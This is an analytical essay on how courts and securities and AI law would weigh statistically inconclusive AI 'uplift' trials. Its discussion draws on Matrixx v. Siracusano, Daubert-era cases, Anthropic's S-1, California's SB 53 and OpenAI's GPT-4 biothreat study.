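The post argues more convincingly that starting from even odds gives a plaintiff most of what they need to win, because the slightest favourable evidence then makes the claim more likely than not. A flat prior has the same effect on a claim of any uplift, since it splits the probability equally between the chatbot helping and hindering. The presumption that a defendant is not liable decides who loses when the evidence is balanced, but it does not require a juror to believe either that chatbots are useless in a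 laboratory or that they are useful.

Neither side could have adjusted the forecasts to suit its case, because 77 people recorded them before anyone outside the study knew the results. That is their one advantage over a prior that an expert makes up for trial. But the forecasts are opinions, and they probably reflect evidence the jury would also hear directly, such as the models' high scores on biology tests. A juror who used the forecasts as a prior and then added the test scores would count the same evidence twice.

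The most defensible approach is to let an expert present the forecasts as evidence of what informed people expected, along with how wrong those forecasts turned out to be. The expert could show the jury a range of priors, as in the table above, and let them choose. A single figure of 84% would hide the choice of prior, which is the most important judgment in the case, inside a calculation that few jurors could check. If the verdict depends on which reasonable prior the jury chooses, the party with the burden of proof needs evidence beyond the trial's result.

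### When "more likely than not" means a doubling

A victim who sues over an actual attack must show that this attacker would probably have failed without AI. In the invented trial, about six of the sixteen successes in the AI arm, or 37.5%, were due to AI. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the share is:

(RR − 1) / RR

The share passes 50% only when the ratio is above 2. Some American courts have made this a test. In 1995, in the Daubert case over the pregnancy drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court required either specific evidence that the drug had injured the plaintiffs or proof that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In Allison v. McGhan Medical Corp. (1999), about silicone breast implants, one study had found a statistically significant ratio of 1.24. The trial judge thought this was too close to 1 to be taken seriously as proof of causation.

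Barnes explains that such a study can be entirely believable and still prove too little. On this view, a plaintiff who relies on statistics alone must persuade the court that the ratio is probably right and that it exceeds 2. For Active Site's trial, the probabilities given above for a ratio above 2 are all well below 50%. Even if the court fully believed the pooled estimate of 1.32, only about 24% of successes would be attributable to AI.

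Zhang is the exception because its whole interval, 2.63 to 6.87, lies above 2. The interval is for an odds ratio, but with a starting accuracy of 5% it still implies a probability above 99% that AI more than doubled accuracy. About 70% of correct answers would then be due to AI. But these were answers to written and computer-based problems, and a victim would have to connect them to an attack that someone carried out with physical materials.

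The formula counts only net gains. If AI misled some people who would otherwise have succeeded, it caused more of the successes than the formula shows. Barnes notes that courts may also accept a ratio below 2 when there is evidence about the particular case. In a suit against an AI company, that evidence could be the attacker's chat logs, which might show that an attempt failed, the attacker asked about it, and a second attempt worked because of the answer.

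## What did Matrixx v. Siracusano decide about significance?

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat evidence of harm as irrelevant just because it was not statistically significant. A plaintiff whose trial result missed the 5% threshold will probably cite the case, but it helps only modestly in proving uplift. The plaintiffs in *Matrixx* were shareholders who had to show that the evidence would have mattered to investors, which is much easier than showing that a product caused an injury. The ruling matters more for what an AI developer may say in public about its own trials.

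### The reports about Zicam

Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc nasal spray and gel that allegedly made up about 70% of its sales. In 1999 a doctor, Alan Hirsch, called the company about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell, possibly because of the gel. In 2002 Miriam Linschoten of the University of Colorado told a Matrixx vice president about earlier studies linking zinc to loss of smell. The vice president said other customers had complained too, but the company had done no studies. By September 2003 Linschoten's colleague Bruce Jafek had seen ten such patients. When the two researchers prepared a conference poster about the patients, Matrixx told Jafek he could not use the product's name, and he removed it.

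Matrixx meanwhile told investors to expect revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%. It warned in a November 2003 filing that product-liability claims could hurt the business "whether or not proven to be valid", but did not mention that two people had already sued.

On 30 January 2004 a news agency reported that the FDA was looking into complaints, and the share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx responded with a press release calling the alleged link "completely unfounded and misleading". It cited two randomised trials in which nobody had reported losing their sense of smell, and in which side effects overall showed "no statistically significant difference" between zinc and a placebo. The next day the price recovered to $13.40. On 6 February a television programme covered Jafek's findings and the price dropped to $9.94, about a quarter below its level three days earlier. Two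 weeks later Matrixx disclosed that an expert panel it had convened had found too little evidence to say whether the zinc affected smell.

Unless the trials in the press release were very large, they could not have established whether the drug causes loss of smell. If 100 people take a drug and none loses their sense of smell, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### From dismissal to a unanimous ruling

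Investors who bought Matrixx shares between October 2003 and February 2004 sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5. The rule forbids misstating a material fact or leaving out one that is needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Investors must also prove scienter, an intent to deceive. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that deliberate recklessness is enough.

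The district court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. It followed Carter-Wallace (2000), a decision by the federal appeals court in New York, and held that the complaints were not material without a statistically significant correlation between Zicam and loss of smell. The appeals court for California and neighbouring states disagreed and revived the suit. The Supreme Court then resolved the split between the appeals courts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

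The investors won 9–0. SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) lists briefs from the drug and biotechnology trade associations supporting the company. The federal government supported the investors, as did Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak, two economists known for attacking significance tests.

### The "total mix" test

The Court applied a test from Basic v. Levinson (1988). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The company in Basic had denied being in merger talks while holding preliminary ones, and it argued that such talks are never material until the parties agree in principle. The Court rejected that rule, reasoning that any test that always treats a single fact as decisive will cover too much or too little.

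Matrixx proposed the same kind of rule, with statistical significance as the single fact. It argued that investors care only about reliable signs that a product causes harm, and that reports of side effects are reliable signs only if they are statistically significant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, rejected the second claim. Doctors also consider timing, biological plausibility and consistency between sources. Sometimes they cannot get statistically significant data, because the harm is rare or because a randomised trial would be unethical.

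Regulators also act without statistically significant data. In 2009 the FDA cited none when it warned Matrixx that Zicam might pose a serious risk. It relied on 130 reports of lost smell, the scarcity of such reports about other nasal cold remedies, and published research on zinc. Sotomayor reasoned that if doctors and regulators act on such evidence, investors sometimes would too. The fall in Matrixx's share price in February 2004 also suggests this, though the Court did not rely on it.

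Companies do not have to disclose every complaint under the ruling. The FDA logged nearly 500,000 reports of side effects in 2009, and people who take a drug sometimes fall ill for other reasons. Sotomayor required "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. In this case, it came from medical professionals' reports about more than ten patients, earlier research on zinc and the product's importance to the company. Statistical significance remains relevant but does not decide every case.

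Matrixx also argued that it had kept quiet because it thought the reports were too few to mean anything. The Court found it at least as plausible that Matrixx had recklessly concealed them. The company had told Linschoten that it had hired a consultant, asked her to join planned animal studies and kept its product's name off Jafek's poster, all of which it would have had less reason to do if it thought the reports were meaningless.

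### Which parts bind other courts

Lower courts must follow the holding of a Supreme Court decision, meaning the points the Court had to settle to decide the case. They may find its other remarks, called dicta, persuasive but need not follow them. In Matrixx, the Court held that investors can adequately allege materiality and scienter without alleging statistical significance. This holding concerns only the pleading stage, when a court assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, without requiring proof, and asks whether they make a plausible case.

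Sotomayor also noted that courts "frequently permit expert testimony on causation based on evidence other than statistical significance", and cited three appeals court decisions. A plaintiff in an uplift case would most like to quote this sentence, but it is dicta. She added that the Court need not consider whether the judges in those cases had been right to admit the testimony, and that it was not attempting "to define here what constitutes reliable evidence of causation".

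Her statement that doctors and regulators rely on non-significant evidence is harder to dismiss, because the Court's decision depended on it. But it describes their practice, and courts have their own standard of proof.

### What the critics say

At the oral argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. James Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx's lawyer, Jonathan Hacker, stressed that there were only a handful of reports and millions of products, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. Justice Elena Kagan remarked that nobody would call the ten cases statistically significant. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) objects that the Court never explained how anyone could test a series of case reports for significance.

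A significance test would need the number of users and the rate at which similar people lose their sense of smell without the spray. Suppose a million people used the spray and ten lost their sense of smell soon afterwards. If five in a million would have lost it anyway, chance alone would produce ten or more cases about 3% of the time. If the background rate were eight in a million, that probability would be about 28%. Whether the ten reports are significant therefore depends on a background rate that the reports do not contain. Colds can also damage the sense of smell, as Matrixx pointed out, and people who buy cold remedies generally have colds.

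In *The Mattrix* (2011), Kaye accepts the result but argues that Sotomayor conflated statistical significance with study design. Significance concerns whether chance could easily explain a difference between users and non-users, while study design concerns whether something else, such as the cold itself, could explain it. Sotomayor gave the ethics of randomised trials as one reason statistically significant data might be missing, but randomisation is part of study design, and a study without it can still produce a significant result. She also counted one patient's immediate loss of smell as evidence of a "reliable causal link". Kaye objects that such reports may justify further research but do not prove causation.

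A small study can easily miss a real effect, so Kaye goes too far in adding that there is little reason for further studies when a study finds no significant association.

The main weakness of the Zicam reports was their design, because they had no control group. Active Site's uplift trial was randomised but had very few successes on its main outcome, so the main doubt about whether AI helped its participants is chance. A lawyer who cites Matrixx to argue that other evidence can make up for a missing significant result would have to produce that evidence, such as chat transcripts that show the AI correcting participants' mistakes. The point about ethics is also weaker for uplift, because researchers can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus but can run a randomised trial with a harmless version of the task, as Active Site did.

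Nathan Schachtman, a defence lawyer, is harsher. In *Siracusano Dicta Infects Daubert Decisions*, he calls the discussion of causation unnecessary and "demonstrably incorrect", and complains that it had already misled one court handling consolidated lawsuits.

Bexis, a defence lawyer who writes for the Drug and Device Law blog, calls one of the three cited decisions, Wells v. Ortho (1986), an "abomination". In that case, an appeals court upheld damages for a child whose birth defects her family blamed on a spermicide, and said that the family did not need studies showing a statistically significant association. The decision also predates Daubert, the 1993 ruling that required federal judges to check whether expert evidence is reliable. The other two decisions involved doctors who identified the cause of one patient's illness by ruling out alternatives, so they give little guidance on how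 a court should treat a controlled trial with a p-value of 0.21.

But Bexis admits that defence lawyers had never persuaded courts to read Daubert as limiting experts to statistically significant studies, so Sotomayor was describing existing law on that point.

The best defence of the passage is that the Court only needed to predict how investors would behave. Investors try to anticipate regulators and customers, who do not wait for proof. In a footnote, the Court quoted the federal judges' reference manual, which says risk assessors may heed any evidence that "points to a need for caution" instead of asking whether causation is more likely than not. Matrixx conceded that medical experts rely on evidence other than statistical significance. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, though the citation to Wells does not strengthen it.

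### May a developer leave out a positive trial result?

Suppose a developer ran the invented trial described earlier, which gave a risk ratio of 1.6 that was not statistically significant, and then announced that its model gives "no meaningful uplift" without mentioning the trial.

Under Matrixx, if investors sued, the developer could not win simply by pointing to the p-value. The investors would still have to show that the result was material. A randomised trial by the developer's own staff has a better source and design than a handful of complaints. The result would matter more if it matched other studies, concerned the developer's most profitable model, or could force the developer to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards.

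The developer would have reasonable replies. AI companies run many tests, and the Court in Basic worried about burying shareholders in trivial information. Investors can already read published studies that found much larger uplift on written tasks, so another inconclusive result might not change the total mix. The developer could also argue that six extra successes per hundred people is not "meaningful". That reply is weak if the developer never defined the word, because the trial did not rule out an uplift of 15 points.

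Calling the statement an opinion would not fully protect the developer either. In Omnicare (2015), a case about a company's registration statement, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If a developer says it believes its model gives no meaningful uplift, an investor would probably assume that the developer's own trial had not pointed toward uplift.

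Rule 10b-5 does not require a company to disclose all material information, and the Court noted that companies can control what they must disclose by controlling what they say. The table applies this to the invented trial.

| What the developer says | Would leaving out the result mislead investors? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about uplift | Not under Rule 10b-5, if no other rule requires disclosure | Precedent (Matrixx and Basic) |
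| "We cannot rule out uplift" | Probably not, because the result fits the statement | Inference |
| "Our trial found no statistically significant uplift" | Possibly, if investors would take it to mean that the trial found no uplift | Inference from the ruling on Matrixx's press release |
| "Our model gives no meaningful uplift" | Probably, if the result was material | Inference |

The third statement is literally true, and as far as the complaint showed, Matrixx's sentence about side effects was too. But the Court objected that the press release suggested studies had shown Zicam does not cause loss of smell, when the company had done no studies on that question. Giving the estimate and the interval would avoid the problem. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* advises companies that speak on such subjects to consider seriously whether to disclose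 statistically insignificant data.

Anthropic has used wording closer to the second row. It described its stronger weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary decision" prompted by the model's improving test results. A company that added safeguards because of a trial but told investors there was no uplift would be in a worse position. Investors could cite the safeguards, like Matrixx's consultant and planned animal studies, as evidence that the company took the result seriously.

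### What Anthropic told its investors

These questions became practical when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. The sale raised $81.3 billion and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

Anthropic's October S-1 filing contained many warnings about misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that attackers have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and that misuse "in the domain of biology" could do even greater harm. Anthropic also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors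 fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and that the company warned that failed safeguards could harm its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless thinks the company downplayed the danger "quite a lot".

The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote do not claim that Claude gives no uplift, so a non-significant trial result would not contradict them. A harder problem is that a warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it already has. Matrixx warned that lawsuits could hurt it after people had already sued. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, the federal appeals court for California let investors sue over risk warnings that the company had left unchanged after it found a privacy bug. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have supported biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked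 misuse of its AI*. Investors therefore knew about those attempts before they read the prospectus.

One inconclusive trial would probably not make such a warning misleading, because it would not mean that the risk had come true, but a large, clear uplift in an unpublished trial might. This is an inference from cases about lawsuits and software bugs.

A company is also less free to omit information from a registration statement than it is under Rule 10b-5 alone, because federal rules require a company selling shares to describe its material risks. Investors can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it meant to deceive them. A developer that left a material uplift result out of its prospectus would face more legal risk than one that did not mention uplift in a blog post.

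### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to statements that have nothing to do with selling shares (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier developer of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty for violations applies only to large developers.

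The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one is not protected. Legislators added this exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Suppose an executive sincerely believes that a null result means no uplift and says so in an interview. However sincere, the statement is hard to call reasonable if the company's statisticians knew the trial was too small to detect a doubling. The executive would have a better defence if the statisticians had advised that the trial was large enough. A developer that published the estimate, the interval and the trial's limits would face little legal risk.

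SB 53 does not define "materially". A court could borrow the total-mix test, but would have to replace the reasonable investor. The legislature said it wanted accurate information for "the government and the public", which suggests using a reasonable official or member of the public instead. Such a reader might care about a small chance of catastrophe even if it would barely affect the share price. Unlike Rule 10b-5, the ban does not expressly mention omissions, though a statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. This reading is inferred from the statute's wording, and Matrixx would not bind a court applying SB 53 because it interprets federal securities law.

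*What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* raises the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Silence is also the safest course under Rule 10b-5. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If an uplift trial was part of an assessment under the company's framework, the summary should cover its result, although the company may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. The objection is stronger for interviews and blog posts, where companies can say less. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring the largest developers to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and publish what they find.

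Shareholders are probably a bigger financial threat to a company of Anthropic's size than SB 53's penalties. If the shares fell 10% below the offer price, people who bought them in Anthropic's November sale would lose about $8 billion, and they could try to recover some of that if the company had misled them.

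## Will a court accept a trial result that is not significant?

American judges often let an expert rely on a result that is not statistically significant, as long as other evidence supports the same conclusion and the expert does not overstate the result. A plaintiff who relies on one such result alone will usually lose. Judges apply separate tests for admissibility and sufficiency, so such a result can be admissible but insufficient.

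### Admissibility and sufficiency

Evidence is admissible if the jury may hear it. The leading case on scientific experts in federal court is Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a dispute over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin causes birth defects. Lower courts had excluded the families' experts because scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced that rule with a more flexible one, under which a judge may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it.

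A randomised uplift trial does well on that list. Kaye and Stern tell judges that suitably designed statistical studies of a relevant issue are generally admissible, and that lawyers more often dispute how much weight to give them. The harder question is what an expert may conclude from the trial.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that question. Since 1 December 2023, it has required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) explains that the rule changed because many courts had let juries weigh testimony based on thin data or misapplied methods, although the rule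 already made those flaws grounds for exclusion.

Capra, who served the committee that wrote the amendment, also drafted an explicit ban on overstated conclusions. The committee rejected it, partly because it feared endless arguments over an expert's choice of words. It settled for a note that each opinion "must stay within the bounds of what can be concluded" from the expert's basis and method. Under that note, an expert could probably testify that AI may have helped Active Site's beginners grow cells. Testifying that the trial proves AI helps attackers would go too far.

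The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 applies to whether an expert's opinion is reliable, not whether it is true. An expert can reason reliably from a trial and still be wrong, and the jury may hear two reliable experts who disagree.

Evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could find the disputed fact from all the admitted evidence, under the applicable standard of proof. The duty to meet this test is called the burden of production, and a judge can decide before trial or after a verdict that a party has not met it. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the case normally ends.

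Rule 702 does not bind state courts. In California, where the four nonprofits filed their November 2026 suit, the state supreme court's decision in Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012) likewise requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinion. But a judge decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury, so the same judge screens and weighs the evidence. Whether the evidence is sufficient would therefore probably matter more in that suit than whether it is admissible.

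### Bendectin and the rise and fall of a strict rule

In Brock v. Merrell Dow (1989), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, came closer than any other federal appeals court to requiring statistical significance. A jury had found that Bendectin caused Rachel Brock's birth defect, and the court threw out the verdict. On rehearing, it reworded its opinion to say that the lack of statistically significant epidemiological proof was fatal to the family's case. The jury had already heard the experts, so the court was ruling on whether the evidence was sufficient to support the verdict. The judges left open the possibility that later plaintiffs could succeed if significant studies appeared.

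The Brock court wrongly thought that confidence intervals account for bias as well as chance, including the possibility that mothers of children with birth defects remember their medicines better than other mothers. Kaye and Stern point out that interviewing every mother would remove sampling error but not the difference in memory.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a looser view a year later in DeLuca v. Merrell Dow. The family's expert, Alan Done, had reanalysed published data and argued that significance testing was unnecessary. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the appeals court sent the case back because the rules of evidence did not require evidence to meet the 5% level to be admitted, and courts had to decide for themselves which errors they could tolerate.

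But the appeals court added that, if the family relied on statistics alone, the evidence would have to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. The trial judge then held a hearing and excluded Done's testimony again, and this time the appeals court agreed. DeLuca is therefore good authority against a fixed significance rule, but it gives little support to the idea that an expert can ignore chance.

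### What rescued the ephedra experts, and what sank others

An expert with a non-significant result needs other evidence as well, as the ephedra litigation shows. The plaintiffs' experts had one study of bleeding strokes, with a confidence interval that ran down to 0.84. Rakoff admitted their testimony because they had much more evidence than that: published cases of heart attacks and strokes soon after use, an accepted account of how ephedrine stimulates the heart and narrows blood vessels, and data on trial participants whose blood pressure or heart rate had risen unusually far.

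At least three of the experts had expressed virtually the same view before they were involved in the litigation, and so had the FDA when it banned ephedra. Rakoff wrote, "Inconclusive science is not the same as junk science," and compared the experts to an art appraiser, who may give an opinion on a painting when laboratory tests are inconclusive.

Even so, Rakoff excluded opinions with weaker support. He barred the experts from testifying that ephedra disturbs the heart's electrical rhythm, because a defence cardiologist had found measurement errors for two of the 15 people in the key study and the plaintiffs never answered the criticism. An expert who relies on a non-significant result needs supporting evidence for the particular claim.

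In the Zoloft litigation, parents blamed the antidepressant for heart defects in their children. Their statistician, Nicholas Jewell, combined and reanalysed earlier studies and treated some non-significant results as evidence of a trend. In 2017 the Third Circuit again declined to make significance a requirement. It recognised that a study can fail to reach significance even when the effect is real, for example because it has too little power, and that a significant result can occur without a real effect. But it upheld the exclusion of Jewell's testimony because he had applied accepted techniques inconsistently and without explaining why.

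Jewell was also an expert for the women suing over Lipitor. In one analysis, he got a non-significant result from a standard test, then relied on a different test that gave a significant one. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

Another Lipitor expert, Sonal Singh, wanted to testify about the low dose, for which the main trial's hazard ratio of 1.15 was not significant. The trial judge excluded that opinion because the plaintiffs had not shown that epidemiologists infer causation without first finding a significant association. The Fourth Circuit agreed on the facts of that case, but did not hold that experts always need a significant result. Singh could testify about the highest dose, for which the evidence was significant. The plaintiffs still lost, despite having admissible evidence that the drug could cause diabetes, because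 none could show that it had caused her own.

### Rulings since the 2023 amendment

The main appeals court rulings of 2025 and 2026 under the amended rule depended on how experts reasoned rather than on whether a p-value was below 5%. The most helpful to plaintiffs is the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), which binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Families claimed that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy had caused autism and attention-deficit disorder. The trial judge had excluded all five of their experts and ended about 550 cases. In July 2026 the appeals court ruled that the judge had been wrong about three of them, although it accepted that no study had established a causal link.

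The Second Circuit reasoned that qualified scientists were using methods common in their fields on a question on which scientists disagree. It upheld the exclusion of a fourth expert, who said 28 or more days of use was dangerous, because the expert never explained how the studies led to that figure. A court could exclude an expert who extrapolates from laboratory tasks to the risk of an attack on the same ground.

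Defence lawyers dislike the ruling. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the judges asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted when they should have asked whether the experts applied them reliably. Schachtman (2026), in *Acetaminophen*, complains that the judges ignored the requirement of sufficient facts or data. An opposing lawyer would naturally raise that requirement against an expert who relies on a trial with nine successes.

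Other appeals courts have been stricter. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a 2025 case about a weedkiller and blood cancer, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that judges should not presume that an expert's testimony is admissible, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). The Ninth Circuit covers California, so its view matters for federal suits there. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had decided Brock, considered an oil-spill worker's claim that crude oil had caused his cancer. Alston & Bird's *Toxic (Re)Tort* reports that the court refused to require every expert to give an exact dose but still excluded the worker's expert, so a plaintiff can lose even after persuading a court to reject a strict rule.

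A significant result does not guarantee admission either. Workers and neighbours of a Lockheed Martin plant in Florida claimed that its chemicals had given them neurological diseases. Their statistician found significantly higher death rates from such diseases near the plant. In *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation*, the Eleventh Circuit nevertheless upheld the exclusion of the two experts on causation (Brasher, 2026). One had not explained how he weighed the studies, and the other had largely adopted his colleagues' conclusions.

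### "Two or three standard deviations" in discrimination cases

Courts have been much more willing to use a numerical guide in discrimination cases. In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a Texas prisoner challenged the selection of grand jurors in a county where 79% of people were Mexican American. Over 11 years, 339 of the 870 people summoned were Mexican American, when a random draw would have produced about 688. The gap was about 29 standard deviations (here, the same as standard errors). The Supreme Court said in a footnote that with large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Kaye and Stern note that gaps of two and three standard deviations correspond to two-tailed p-values of about 5% and 0.3%.

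The Court used the same measure three months later in Hazelwood School District v. United States. The district, in suburban St Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations when compared with teachers in the whole St Louis area, 15.4% of whom were Black, but only about 1.7 when compared with teachers outside the city, 5.7% of whom were Black. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which comparison was right.

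The gap between the arms in Active Site's cell-growing task was also about 1.7 standard errors. A plaintiff in an uplift case could not meet the Castaneda guideline with that result, but there are good reasons not to apply it. In a case about a jury list or a hiring record, the court asks whether a supposedly neutral process could have produced it by chance. If not, suspicion falls on the people who ran the process, who can then offer an explanation. In an uplift case, ruling out chance would show only that AI helped the volunteers, and the plaintiff would still have to connect that help to a danger or an injury.

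Discrimination law doesn't treat the guideline as a rigid rule either. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988), four justices wrote that no particular number of standard deviations decides whether an employee has made out a case. Hazelwood is more useful for uplift as a warning about baselines, because whether the gap was significant depended on which teachers the Court used for comparison. An uplift result similarly depends on what the control arm is allowed to use.

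### What the Reference Manual tells judges

Federal judges can look up these questions in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The law firm Dechert notes that it came out on 31 December 2025 and expects courts to consult it when making rulings that could decide a case. The Second Circuit cited it repeatedly in *Rutledge*. The Manual is only guidance, so judges may disagree with it.

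In their chapter on statistics, Kaye and Stern call the 5% and 1% levels "simply common conventions". They also warn that a significant difference may be too small to matter. In Apsley v. Boeing (2012), older workers lost before trial. Their evidence had a p-value of one in 50,000, but the shortfall was only about 50 people out of nearly 7,300 hired.

The remark about conventions helps plaintiffs, but a footnote to it favours defendants. Some judges have taken statisticians' criticism of rigid thresholds as a reason to admit almost any properly conducted study. Kaye and Stern cite a 2016 price-fixing case, In re Urethane Antitrust Litigation, in which the judge admitted findings with p-values of 7.2% and 19.2% and suggested that even 50% might be acceptable. Kaye and Stern object that large p-values are not reliable evidence of an effect, so "very large p-values go to the admissibility as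 well as the weight" of the evidence.

They do not define "very large". A court would probably accept the result for growing cells, which has a p-value of 0.059. The invented trial's 0.21 is slightly above the higher figure in the Urethane case, so a judge could accept or reject it. Nobody could sensibly offer Active Site's main result, with its p-value of 0.759, as proof that AI helped.

The footnote makes most sense when an expert has only one study. Judges who applied it to each study separately could discard good evidence. If five independent trials of the same size and type each gave a two-tailed p-value of 0.20 in the same direction, their combined p-value would be about 0.004. An expert should therefore present such trials as a group and explain how they chose them.

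### Choices that lawyers would attack

Much of the argument over an uplift trial would be about choices that can produce different results from the same data. In Active Site's case, the pooled model would be attacked most, because it moved the risk ratio for the core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. A defence lawyer would compare it with Jewell's second test. The comparison is not quite fair, since Active Site's team published the disappointing registered result next to the pooled one, and similar models produced similar results. Their work was also unconnected to any lawsuit, and when the Daubert case returned to the lower courts, the Ninth Circuit treated research done independently of litigation as a good sign of reliability.

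Rutledge offers some support for pooling too. The plaintiffs' main expert had assessed autism and attention-deficit disorder together, and the trial judge thought the two conditions needed separate analyses. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, the appeals court answered that the combined analysis "may well prove unconvincing to a jury" but that this was no reason to exclude it. An expert who pools laboratory tasks would also have to explain why help with one task is informative about the others.

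A judge may worry more about the model being Bayesian than about the pooling. According to Kaye and Stern, Bayesian analyses have rarely been used in court, except in paternity testing and in software for interpreting DNA mixtures. They add that statisticians increasingly use Bayesian methods to estimate several related effects at once, such as the benefit of coaching for a test at different schools. Estimating those effects closely resembles analyzing a trial with five related tasks. A judge should probably admit the model if the expert also presents the registered result.

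Disputes over whether to use a one-tailed or two-tailed test are easier to resolve, because the choice matters little if the expert discloses it. Kaye and Stern note that researchers regard one-tailed significance at the 5% level as weak evidence, and that no weaker standard is in common use. Active Site registered its one-tailed test in advance, so nobody can accuse it of switching tests after seeing the results. An expert who gave both p-values for growing cells, 0.059 one-tailed and about 0.1 two-tailed, would leave the other side little to object to.

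Because some participants dropped out, an expert should first present the safer result, which covers all 153 people (p = 0.059 for growing cells). The expert could then show the result for the 128 who stayed (p = 0.025) as an estimate for people who persist. The Second Circuit held in Rutledge that preferring one study to another is not cherry-picking if the expert has a coherent and scientifically plausible reason, and the same should apply to two analyses of one study. But an expert who showed the jury only the result for those who stayed would be hiding that the other analysis missed the threshold.

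### OpenAI's GPT-4 study and the number of tests

A 2024 dispute shows how the number of comparisons can determine what a company reports. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

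All participants wrote answers to five research tasks, and graders scored them without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. It raised the students' average scores by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI found no clear effect on how original the answers were, how long people took or how hard they found the tasks.

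OpenAI had 50 comparisons to make, across five measures, five tasks and two groups. It used one-tailed tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If all 50 counted, a result needed a p-value below 0.001. None of the results was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

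Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, called the Bonferroni correction needless and inappropriate. Researchers use it to guard against trying many comparisons and reporting the one that happens to be significant. Marcus argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether AI makes people more accurate, and that a single test could answer it. On this view, the correction made a worrying result look reassuring. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identified the correction as the main point of contention.

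The case for the correction is that running 50 tests makes a false positive more likely. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, each at the 5% level, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one false positive. The tests were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks, so the true chance would be lower but still well above 5%. OpenAI also does not report having chosen total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. Choosing it after seeing 50 results would be a mild form of the fishing that Marcus described.

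The correction was suitable for testing which tasks and measures GPT-4 improved, but too severe for testing whether GPT-4 improved accuracy overall. Marcus was right that most people cared about overall accuracy. It would have been better to name total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand and test it once in each group, with a threshold of 0.025.

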